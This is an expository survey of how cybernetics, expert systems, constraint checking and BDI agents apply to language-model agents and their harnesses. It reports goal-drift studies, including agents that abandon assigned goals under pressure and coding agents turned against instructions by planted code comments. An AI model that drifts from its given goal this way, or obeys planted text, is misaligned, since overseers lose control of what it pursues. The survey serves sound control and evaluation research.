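# Pre-deep-learning methods for controlling machines, applied to language-model agents

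## The four older traditions and what a language-model agent changes

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives) repeatedly chooses actions and receives their results. People use such agents to write software, operate computers and look things up, often without anyone watching each step. Keeping an agent on its task and within its permissions is a control problem. Between the 1940s and about 2010, four research traditions produced methods for problems of this kind: cybernetics, expert systems, rule-based constraint checking, and agent architectures with explicit goals. All four took shape before deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, came to dominate artificial intelligence in the 2010s.

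### The four traditions

Cybernetics treats control in machines and in living bodies as one subject. Wiener named the field in *Cybernetics* (1948), and its founders met at ten conferences between 1946 and 1953 (Ryan, 2008, *What is a Systems Approach?*). The ideas grew out of a wartime attempt to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the predictor was unsuccessful but led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the present state and a desired one. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) had already made the idea precise by describing negative feedback, in which the margin of error between an object and its goal controls what the object does next. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because its motion, however orderly,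 has no final condition to move towards.

The best-known cybernetic machine is the homeostat, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby began to design in 1946. *The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016) describes four identical units made from military surplus parts, each with a vane that swung in a trough of water and sent current to the other three when it left the centre. If a vane swung too far, a switch stepped to another setting of that unit's wiring, taken from a table of random numbers, and kept stepping until the vanes settled in the middle. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations to search. Ashby wanted to know how a machine could hold a quantity steady against disturbances that nobody had listed for it. His law of requisite variety sets a minimum on the range of responses the machine needs to do this.

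Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, addressed a different problem, which was how to get a specialist's judgement into a program and keep the program faithful to it. An expert system gives advice by applying production rules taken from human experts. A production rule is an if-then statement that the program applies whenever its condition matches the stored facts. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections using roughly five hundred such rules. One of them is roughly as follows: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism is *Bacteroides*. XCON, which John McDermott wrote at Carnegie Mellon for the Digital Equipment Corporation around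 1980, checked customers' orders for computers and worked out how the parts fitted together. Its rule base kept growing for years.

Rule sets of that size needed checking, and the field came to distinguish verification from validation. Verification establishes that a system or rule set meets stated formal properties, for example that no two rules draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Validation establishes that the system does its real job well enough, usually by running it on test cases and asking experts to judge the answers. MYCIN could have passed verification and failed validation, because a consistent rule set can still recommend the wrong drug.

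Rule-based constraint checking was a habit shared by database, security and safety engineers more than a school. It leaves the choice of action to another person or program and tests only whether the result is allowed. Database programs of the 1970s rejected updates that broke a declared condition, such as that every order must belong to a customer. In computer security, James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force set out the reference monitor, a component that every access must pass through, that the controlled program cannot alter, and that is small enough to verify. A few years later, the MITRE Corporation built a prototype on this plan for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. The aim was to keep a program within limits without trusting its code, so of the four traditions, this one has the starting point most like that of someone who has to control a language-model agent.

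The explicit-goal agents came last, mostly from the 1980s on. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed at Carnegie Mellon, picks one operator (a possible next step) at a time. When its rules do not settle the choice, it creates a smaller problem to settle it and saves the answer as a new production rule, so it does not have to repeat the search. The belief-desire-intention architecture, or BDI, keeps separate records of what an agent believes, wants and has committed to. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) sums up the problem that BDI solves as goal drift and endless replanning during long tasks, which also describes a problem with coding agents today.

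### How a language-model agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. A program around the model first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. The prompt contains standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to, the current folder, and finally the user's request. The model receives this text as tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and produces new tokens that form either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The surrounding program, not the model, runs the command. It then appends the output (here, the contents of the README) to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. The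 cycle ends when the model produces a message to the user without another tool call.

One request can take hundreds of rounds, and the prompt grows with each. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for a single query, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once its length passes a threshold. This step is called compaction.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a paper that argues for a return to cybernetics, write the whole cycle as a control system. In the letters that control engineers commonly use, it comes to this:

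$$u_t \sim P_\theta(u \mid x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = F_\theta(x_t, u_t, y_t)$$

Here *x* is the context at step *t*, *u* the action, *y* the observation that comes back, *P* the model, and θ the model's learned parameters. The sign ∼ means that the action is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions. The function *F* updates the context. Wang and colleagues give *F* the same subscript θ as the model, which is only partly right for Codex. Ordinary code handles most updates, which only append text, but during compaction a model writes the replacement.

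The ordinary program that supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and stores its state is usually called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for coding, and finds the same seven parts in some form: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, coordination of sub-agents, and ways to extend the program. The smallest agent, Mini-SWE-Agent, needs about 100 lines for all of this. Its one tool runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and its safety subsystem consists of limits on cost and steps. These limits meet a requirement in *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), which says a harness must contain at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

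Changing the harness can change an agent's behaviour considerably. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test in which the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The test had only 50 tasks, so the scores amount to one success and six, too few for the sixfold ratio to be reliable. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which holds the model fixed across 35 harness releases, explains that an update can have this effect by altering which tools exist, how the program manages context, or when the loop stops.

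A language model is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, not from rules that a person wrote. The harness can contain both written code and learned components. Codex confines commands with written policy rules and with a sandbox, an operating-system barrier around what a command can touch, but Barbaste and colleagues also found a language model in its permission system, reviewing some requests for approval. We therefore cannot assume that a control in the harness is ordinary code without checking.

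### Five conditions the older methods relied on

The older methods worked because the machines they governed met five conditions. Builders seldom had to state these conditions, because writing a program by hand was enough to satisfy most of them. Each tradition depended on some conditions more than others. For example, constraint checking depends little on goals, and a thermostat has no rules to interpret.

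| Condition | An older case | Inside the model | In the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed vocabulary of states and actions | MYCIN's lists of organisms and drugs | No | Yes for narrow tools, no for an open shell |
| Internal state that people can read | The facts in Soar's working memory | No | Mostly |
| An interpreter that applies rules the same way every time | MYCIN's rule interpreter | No | Yes, where the check is ordinary code |
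| A goal stored as data | A BDI agent's intentions | No | As a record, seldom as a controller |
| A usable model of the thing controlled | An autopilot designer's equations for the aircraft | No | No |

**Vocabulary.** A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, but these represent pieces of text, which can be combined in endless ways to express an instruction to delete a file. Tool definitions restore something like MYCIN's lists. In Bolin's example, a weather tool accepts only a latitude and a longitude. However, the same list of tools includes a shell tool that accepts any command, so for purposes of control, an agent with both tools has the vocabulary of the shell.

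**Readable state.** *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) counts programs, tests, tool definitions and logs among the parts of an agent that people can inspect, but excludes the model's internal reasoning. That reasoning consists of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning. The harness is much more readable, though not completely. Codex, for example, carries compacted history partly as encrypted content that the user's machine passes back and forth but cannot read. Memory is also less clearly divided than in Soar, which kept different kinds of memory separate by design. In a language-model agent, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a skill, a fact and a record of a past event are often the same sort of text entry with different tags, and somebody has to rebuild the separation.

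**A uniform interpreter.** A MYCIN rule applied whenever its condition matched the facts. A rule in a prompt is weaker because it only shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow, as does everything else in the context. Codex tells the model in its prompt which folders it may write to, and also uses a sandbox to enforce that limit on shell commands. The sandbox would block a forbidden write even without the message, which can only influence whether the model attempts one. Bolin adds that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from outside servers must provide their own guardrails.

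**The goal.** A BDI interpreter consults the stored intention when it selects an action, so editing that record changes what the agent pursues. Nothing inside a language model corresponds to that record. The task is text in the context, and it acts together with the tendencies training left in the parameters. A harness can write the goal down, and Codex has a tool for keeping a plan, but a written goal doesn't control the agent until something acts on it. Fan and Lan make this distinction in their five-step scale of how deeply a modern system implements an older mechanism. A stored record of an intention reaches only the middle step, and the next step up requires a trigger that carries out the control action by itself. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends building the part that acts on the goal outside the model. The model may propose plans, while explicit rules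 in the surrounding program adopt, monitor and revise them.

**A model of the thing controlled.** This condition fails for all four traditions. Nobody can calculate what a language model will do with a given context the way an aircraft designer can calculate how far a plane rolls when the ailerons move. Harness builders therefore work from rules of thumb, which go out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the end of its context window, so engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, which made the resets useless.

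Cybernetics offered the black-box method for machines whose insides cannot be observed. As Ryan describes it, the method varies the inputs systematically and records the outputs. Wang and colleagues hold that a rich enough history of inputs and outputs can replace knowledge of the internal structure, provided the probes can distinguish different behaviours. This condition is very hard to meet for a language model, because the inputs are all possible texts and each release has to be probed again. The homeostat suggests another approach, since it needed no model of its own wiring. Ashby pointed out that an automatic pilot with its ailerons connected in reverse would worsen every roll to the very end, whereas a homeostat in its place would go wrong only until its switches stepped to a setting that worked. But the homeostat had to fail first, possibly many times and at random, and failures that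 are harmless when a machine is moving vanes in water can do serious damage when an agent is changing a customer's database.

Engineers accepted these losses to gain flexibility. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a spectrum between deterministic planning modules, which can be verified but are less flexible, and language-model planners, which adapt to new situations but are less predictable. Many production systems now combine the two by having the model break a task into steps while fixed constraints govern the tools.

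### Transfers, fails for a stated reason, rediscovered

An older method *transfers* when the conditions it relied on hold where someone applies it, so the technique still provides its original guarantee. For example, checking a payment tool's amount field against a limit is as sound now as it was in a 1970s database.

A method *fails for a stated reason* when a condition it needs is missing and we can name that condition. For example, proving that a list of instructions contains no contradictions does not establish how a model will act on them, because no uniform interpreter turns the instructions into actions. Naming the missing condition also lets people test whether it is still missing when models change.

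Present-day engineers have *rediscovered* a method when they have built the same mechanism under another name, whether or not they knew of the original. It is easy to apply this label too freely. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that much current talk of "agentic AI" relabels what researchers on agents had defined by the mid-1990s, and he has a point about the vocabulary. Fan and Lan use a stricter test. They accept a match between mechanisms only if the components correspond, the connections between them correspond, and at least one property that the original guaranteed survives in the modern version. They record separately whether the modern source cites the older architecture. In the systems they reviewed, resemblance often came from independent convergence. A rediscovered method still has to meet its conditions, and it may have lost one of the original's safeguards.

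Whether a method transfers can depend on whether it is applied inside the model or in the harness around it. For example, a customer-service agent might have the production rule "if a refund exceeds 100 dollars, a person must approve it." As a line in the prompt, the rule fails because no interpreter executes it, even if the model follows it nearly every time. It transfers if the harness checks it on each call to the refund tool, but only while that tool is the agent's only way to issue refunds. An agent that also has a shell with access to the payments database can issue a refund without making any call that matches the rule's condition.

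## Giving the agent a goal and keeping it there

A limit on refunds restricts what an agent may do, but the agent also needs a goal, and it has to keep that goal while prices change, tools fail and new text accumulates in its context. The most detailed older account of how a program can do this comes from research on BDI agents, which keep separate records of beliefs, desires and intentions. An intention usually comes with a plan for carrying it out.

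### The BDI cycle

An agent might have to book a return flight and three hotel nights in Lisbon for at most 600 euros in total. A BDI interpreter, the fixed program that runs such an agent, would repeat five steps.

1. It updates the beliefs. A search result arrives as an event, and the interpreter records that the flight costs 320 euros, deleting any older price that contradicts it.
2. It generates options. A programmer has written a library of plans, each with a triggering event and a condition on the beliefs. Every plan whose trigger and condition both match becomes an option. One plan might book flight and hotel separately, another might buy a package.
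3. It filters the options, discarding those that the beliefs rule out or that clash with existing intentions, and adopts one of the rest as an intention.
4. It executes the next step of an intention. Because it runs a single step at a time, new events can reach it before the plan is finished.
5. It reconsiders, deleting intentions that the beliefs now show to be fulfilled or impossible, and starts again.

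Rao and Georgeff (1995) published a loop of this kind in *BDI Agents*. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the belief revision in the first step, which keeps new information from contradicting what the agent already believes. In *BDI Agent Architectures*, de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan found that the loop's basic components and steps had stayed largely the same across some thirty years of agent languages.

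The languages differ in what they count as a goal. In some, a goal is a procedure to carry out ("run the booking plan"), and the agent keeps it whatever it comes to believe. In others, it is a state to reach ("a booking exists"), which the agent drops once it believes the state holds. de Silva and colleagues also describe maintenance goals, which keep a condition true and trigger a plan when that condition is about to fail. The 600-euro limit in the Lisbon task is closest to a maintenance goal.

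### Why an intention is a commitment

Under classical decision theory, an agent would reconsider what to do whenever anything changes. An ordinary program, once started, runs to the end. Rao and Georgeff reject both approaches for a world that changes about as fast as the agent can compute, because the decision-theoretic agent would spend its time choosing and the ordinary program would carry on with a plan that no longer works.

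The philosopher Michael Bratman had proposed a way between the two, and *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned it into a design. The paper starts from the fact that deliberation takes time, during which the facts it relies on can change. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best action afresh at every instant, but a real one needs intentions to keep some questions settled. Once the Lisbon agent has decided to arrive on the third of the month, it can ignore flights on other days and concentrate on how to get there that day.

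In the design, a compatibility filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and it must take much less computation than full deliberation. An override lists conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway, such as a saving of more than 100 euros. The override can err by triggering a deliberation that leaves the plan unchanged, or by failing to trigger one that would have changed it.

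David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured this trade-off in 1991 using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear. An agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. Their bold agents finished a plan before reconsidering it, while their cautious agents reconsidered at every step. Bold agents scored better when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time deliberating. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed fast, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared.

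By this measure, a language-model agent is as cautious as an agent can be. On every round the model receives the whole context again and produces the next action from it, and nothing in the basic loop marks any question as settled. Caution slowed Kinny and Georgeff's agents, and in a language-model agent it also uses tokens. But the larger problem is probably that each round is another opportunity to leave the task for a bad reason.

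Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, specify when an agent may drop a goal. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it wants *p* to become true, believes that *p* is not true yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be. A weaker version also lets the agent drop the goal under other listed conditions.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated the release condition as a setting that a designer can choose. They call it a commitment strategy and define three. The agent keeps its intention to achieve *p* until the condition on the right holds:

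$$\begin{aligned}
\text{blind:}\quad & \mathrm{BEL}(p)\\
\text{single-minded:}\quad & \mathrm{BEL}(p)\ \lor\ \neg\,\mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{E}\Diamond p)\\
\text{open-minded:}\quad & \mathrm{BEL}(p)\ \lor\ \neg\,\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{E}\Diamond p)
\end{aligned}$$

BEL and GOAL mean that the agent believes something or has it as a goal, and E◇*p* means that *p* eventually comes true in at least one possible future. A blind agent stops only when it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also stops if it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent stops when it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal. In this logic an agent can only have goals it believes are achievable, so an open-minded agent also gives up goals it no longer believes are possible.

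OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, used the single-minded strategy for its landing sequence. The agent responsible kept to a sequence until it believed that every aircraft had landed, or that the next one could not make its assigned time. If the wind changed but all the aircraft could still arrive on schedule, the agent did not recalculate.

### A price change under each strategy

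The Lisbon agent has found a flight for 320 euros and a hotel for 240, for a total of 560. Before it pays, the price of the flight rises to 420, bringing the total to 660. The agent's next step depends on its strategy and the rest of the situation.

| What the agent learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another flight costs 350 euros, for a total of 590 | Keeps the goal, changes the plan | Keeps the goal, changes the plan | Keeps the goal, changes the plan |
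| No combination costs 600 euros or less | Keeps searching | Drops the goal and can report why | Drops the goal and can report why |
| The user cancels the trip, though cheap flights remain | Books anyway | Books anyway | Drops the goal |

All three agents behave the same way in the first row because they are committed to the end, a trip within the budget. Rao and Georgeff also allow commitment to the means, and they draw attention to an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an agent would keep the original flight as long as the plan containing it could still work. None of the agents pays 660 euros, because a trip at that price does not satisfy the goal.

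If the goal is only a sentence in a language model's context, the new price is one more piece of text that arrives after forty rounds of searching. The model may look for another flight or ask the user what to do. It may also pay 660 euros and explain that this was the best offer, or treat the 600 euros as a limit on the flight alone. A good current model would probably respond sensibly, because training makes sensible responses likely. But nobody wrote down the condition that ends the commitment, so users can't look it up beforehand. If compaction also drops the limit from the history and the harness keeps no other copy, the agent no longer has a budget.

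The user could put the strategy in the prompt by telling the agent to stop and ask if nothing costs 600 euros or less. This is worth doing, but like the refund rule, it isn't guaranteed to work, because no uniform interpreter applies it. The strategy does transfer to language-model agents as code in the harness, provided the code can check the condition for dropping the goal. Code can easily add up two prices from a booking tool, but noticing from an email that the user no longer wants to go usually takes another language model, and then a learned model is again deciding whether to drop the goal.

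### Measured goal drift

Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by making agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News and emails then pressed for the other goal without ever ordering the agent to switch. Each stock served only one of the two goals, so the purchases showed which one the agent was following. The score for drift through actions compares the share *r* of available money that went into the right stocks with and without the pressure:

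$$GD = \max(0,\; r_{\text{baseline}} - r_{\text{test}})$$

An agent that invests 80% correctly when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. The researchers ran each condition with 20 random seeds on four then-current models.

When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only" and told the agent to ignore the other goal, reduced drift significantly for every model.

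In a harder version of the test, the agent was instructed to pursue profit first, as a means to its goal of reducing emissions, and then return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after first phases of 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens, though under the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the stocks it still held from the first phase. Across the models, failing to undo earlier actions was a bigger problem than taking new wrong ones.

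The models seem to have drifted because they continued the pattern of their own past behaviour, more than because the goal was too far back in the context. To test the effect of distance, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and drift mostly fell well below its earlier level. They then restored the user messages and replaced the agent's own replies and tool calls with meaningless strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. If it is right, restating the goal every few rounds addresses only part of the problem, because the record of earlier behaviour stays in the context.

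Newer models resist plain pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift in 30 steps. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the goal in this test, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the longest version of the two-phase task. The other models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones.

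A BDI agent taking over the same fund would pursue the stored intention regardless of its predecessor's purchases. Several of these language models responded to the purchases as if they were a second statement of the goal.

Another experiment is close to a direct test of whether editing an agent's goal changes what it pursues. Each model managed the fund for profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions, without adding a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with extended reasoning mostly switched. In an older agent, the edit alone would have changed the behaviour. Someone who changes the goal of a running language-model agent should at least also announce the change in the conversation, and then check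 that the agent's behaviour has changed.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether drift could be predicted without a long run. They gave each model a system prompt with one goal and a user message with the opposite goal, then checked which it followed. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT family, but it was among the models that drifted most, so a single obedience test is a poor substitute for a long run. Results also varied by task. When the task was to rank patients in a simulated emergency room, most models recovered from an inherited history, perhaps because the choices were simpler.

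Some of what these studies score as drift may be caused by faulty instructions. GPT-5 mini kept perfectly to the goal only when the prompt said that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators also have no accepted criterion for separating drift from legitimate adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence. A commitment strategy provides one by listing the reasons for which an agent may drop a goal, so that dropping it for any other reason counts as drift. Somebody has to list those reasons in advance, which is harder for military command than for a travel budget.

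### Keeping beliefs and intentions outside the model

Agent builders already use two parts of the older cycle. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), common agent systems divide a goal into subgoals at the start and check before finishing whether the agent has met it. Because the final check can come after hours of misdirected work, some researchers have added a supervisor that watches the run and intervenes, which is in effect the reconsideration step. The older step tested written conditions, but the supervisor must recognise drift across actions that each look reasonable, so its judgement is learned too.

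Hybrids go further and move the agent's state into ordinary code. Agiollo and Omicini favour this approach and warn designers against abandoning explicit representations of beliefs and goals because a language model seems to make such representations unnecessary. There is still little quantitative evidence for hybrids.

Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, start from the calculation that an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 30 steps without an error in about 4% of attempts, if nothing catches its mistakes. In their system, a language model writes the beliefs, the goal and a plan in a fixed format. Each step has a condition that shows when it is done, preferably one that code can test. In one example, the agent has to work out how long Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record marathon pace. The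 plan is to look up the pace and the distance, divide, and round, and it ends when the belief store contains a final answer.

That last check takes almost no compute and always gives the same result, but it establishes only that an answer exists. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, the system answered five of 53 level-1 questions (9.4%) correctly in a single pass on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Allowing several rounds, in which the agent could revise its plans after wrong answers, raised this to seven (13.2%). A new agent that started with plans from earlier runs again scored 9.4%, although the team judged that its reasoning was better structured. All these figures compare versions of the hybrid with each other, so they don't measure what the BDI loop adds to the model. The main bottleneck was unreliable web search and poor use of tools, which a better record of intentions does not fix.

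An earlier hybrid called NatBDI did show a gain. Lawton and colleagues report that with 13 plans, which people had to write by hand, it did substantially better on simulated science tasks than reinforcement learning alone (learning by trial and reward).

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, separates two ways of losing a goal. An agent may still have the goal but attach it to the wrong thing, as when the Lisbon agent applies its 600 euros to the flight alone, or the goal may be missing from the later context. In Arjmandi's system, the model can only submit proposals in a fixed vocabulary. Ordinary code determines what counts as a belief, and it accepts a rule about the world only after a prediction logged before the action has matched the outcome. The same code stores the current plan, which the acting part of the system consults.

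When Arjmandi switched off the plan store, the rate at which the agent departed from its plan rose from 0.00 to 1.00. The test used one game with three seeds per condition, and the rate was defined for only two of the three seeds without the store. The jump is also partly due to how the rate was measured. With the store off, the program still computed the plan that the full system would have adopted but never showed it to the model, so the score of 1.00 means that the model did not happen to follow a plan it could not see. The result is good evidence that the store was guiding the agent, but weaker evidence that a model without one forgets its goals.

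Neither the full system nor any of the comparison versions completed a level in 52 runs. Arjmandi reports this and makes no claims about performance. An agent can keep perfectly to a plan that does not work, so low drift alone is not a sign of success.

### Checking a plan before it runs

An agent that writes its own plans needs a way to check whether they would work. Classical planning has had one since 1971, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described STRIPS, a planner they developed at the Stanford Research Institute for a mobile robot. In STRIPS, an action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it adds or deletes. PDDL, a standard language from 1998, lets different planners read the same action descriptions, and later versions can handle quantities such as money.

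To check a plan, a program starts from the initial state *s*₀ and goes through the actions in order:

$$\mathrm{pre}(a_i)\subseteq s_{i-1},\qquad s_i=(s_{i-1}\setminus \mathrm{del}(a_i))\cup \mathrm{add}(a_i),\qquad G\subseteq s_n$$

The program checks that each action's preconditions hold in the state before it, then removes the deleted facts and adds the new ones. After the last action, it tests whether the state contains the goal *G*. For the Lisbon trip, suppose each booking requires a balance of at least its price and then subtracts that price. The original plan passes, taking the balance from 600 to 280 and then to 40 euros. At the new price, the flight leaves 180 euros, so the check fails at the second action because the hotel costs 240. Checking a plan takes a single pass through it, even when finding one takes an enormous search.

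In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues based a proposal called LLM-Modulo on this difference. A language model suggests a plan, and external checkers test it. If a checker rejects the plan, its objection goes back into the prompt and the model tries again. Lawton and colleagues use the same arrangement for each step of their plans. Any plan that passes is correct relative to the checkers, however unreliable the model is, but the model may never produce one.

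The early evidence that language models cannot plan by themselves is out of date. Kambhampati's group argued this when GPT-4 produced correct plans for only about 12% of problems in one set of tests. In November 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave models PDDL problems from a recent planning competition and found that GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong classical planner. The models did worse when the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the problems with arbitrary ones, but the decline was smaller than earlier studies had reported for older models.

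A checker is still useful when models plan better, mainly because a model that is right most of the time gives no sign of which plans are wrong. The check takes very little compute, but it is only as reliable as the description of the actions. If the PDDL file omits a city tax, the check will approve a plan that costs too much. If a language model wrote the file, the plan will be checked against any mistakes the model made. Prices can also change between the check and the payment. The method therefore suits plans made of narrow tool calls whose effects someone can list. It can't check a step such as "run this script", because nobody has a complete list of the script's effects.

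### The stored goal and the trained model

All of these methods keep a goal, or a plan for reaching it, where people can read it, but that record may not describe what the model tends to pursue. This was hardly a concern in a BDI agent, because the interpreter's only source of goals was its data. Even so, Rao and Georgeff's rule that an agent acts on its intentions does not stop it from doing other things as well. To prove that a single-minded agent comes to believe it has reached its goal, they had to assume explicitly that it performs only intended actions and does not lose the relevant beliefs along the way. Actually reaching the goal also requires its beliefs to be true. In a language-model agent, the assumption that it performs only intended actions fails wherever the model chooses an action that the stored intention does not determine.

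Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that training itself gives agents goals, in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row and a standing instruction to favour one value over another, such as speed over security. In half of the experiments, comments in the code contained arguments for the other value. They then swapped the two values and repeated the experiments, with ten runs per condition. If only the text in the context mattered, similar pressure should have had a similar effect in both directions.

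When GPT-5 mini was told to skip a repeated security check for speed, it complied at first, but under pressure from the comments it was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth request. When it was told to keep the check, its behaviour hardly changed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned an instruction to pass on user records without anonymising them, but kept to the reverse instruction. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite and gave up privacy under pressure. All three models had the same kind of record in the same harness, so the differences between them must come from the models.

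Some of this behaviour is understandable. One of the strongest comments was a notice that passing on raw user data was banned immediately, because outside auditors had flagged it as critical and the legal department had warned of major fines. A human contractor might well have stopped too. But the agent had no way of knowing whether the comments were true, and anyone able to edit the code could invent a security problem to turn an agent away from legitimate instructions. The study covers only three pairs of values in small, somewhat contrived projects, all concerned with security or privacy, so it does not show how strong such tendencies are elsewhere.

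While designing the fund experiments, Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train for. An email explaining how higher profits would help pensioners influenced the agents more than a blunt demand did. However, their scores cover only goals given in the prompt, and they leave goals acquired in training to later research.

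The objection therefore applies less to using a stored goal for control than to using one as evidence about the model. Saebo and colleagues detected violations by searching the agent's code for a fixed pattern, such as the setting that turns anonymisation off. A harness could run the same search and reject any code that matches, which would enforce that instruction whatever the model's tendencies. Those tendencies would still affect every choice that no pattern covers. To identify them, a tester has to reverse the instruction while keeping the rest of the task the same, as this study did. Even if the agent followed the original and reversed instructions equally often, Wiener's worry that a machine may faithfully pursue a purpose its makers stated badly would remain.

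## Writing the rules and keeping them current

Wiener's worry applies to rules as much as to goals. In MYCIN, a wrong or outdated rule led to wrong advice whenever its condition matched. Builders of expert systems therefore spent much of their effort getting rules from experts and keeping those rules up to date. People who write instructions for language-model agents have the same two tasks but use different tools.

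### From experts to rules

Specialists called knowledge engineers did this work. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes their usual process. They collected five to ten real cases and watched an expert solve some of them, because what experts do can differ from what they say they do. They wrote down the expert's method in semi-formal language, then followed their own text to work through other cases while the expert looked for errors. At first every case exposed something missing, so they had to make terms more precise and add exceptions to simple rules.

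After several rounds, it was useful to bring in other experts to check whether the first one's approach was typical. Schlumberger, an oil-services company, was well into developing a program for interpreting borehole measurements when the team discovered that its first expert worked very differently from several others in the field. At Xerox, a team building a system to help engineers design the paper path of a photocopier wrote more than 20 pages of design knowledge, with over 100 pages of appendices, before writing any code.

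Bobrow and colleagues warn that nobody can simply extract an expert's knowledge. Someone has to structure it to cover the whole range of expected cases and decide where it stops applying. A doctor might say that *Bacteroides* infections often come from the gut. To turn this into the MYCIN rule, somebody also had to decide which sites count as sterile and how strong the evidence is as a number. Doctors seldom have to state either. By the late 1970s, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of the early work on expert systems, was calling knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck. Faster computers did not help, because the work was limited by the time of experts and of people trained to interview them.

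XCON's prototype had about 750 rules in early 1980, and turning it into a product with about 3,500 rules took more than 50 person-years. That is about one new rule per person per week, although some of the time went into other work, such as rebuilding the rule language to run faster.

### XCON's upkeep

About half of XCON's new rules refined knowledge already in the program. About 35% covered new types of computer, and about 15% added new tasks, such as laying out cables. So roughly half of the growth would have been necessary even if the original rules had been perfect, because the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) kept changing its products and expanding the program's job. A group sorted the reported problems by cause, such as a wrong component description or a missing rule, and a particular person was responsible for fixing each kind of fault. Bobrow and colleagues judged maintenance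 costly but well worthwhile, since XCON by then configured over 97% of orders for the computers it was first built for.

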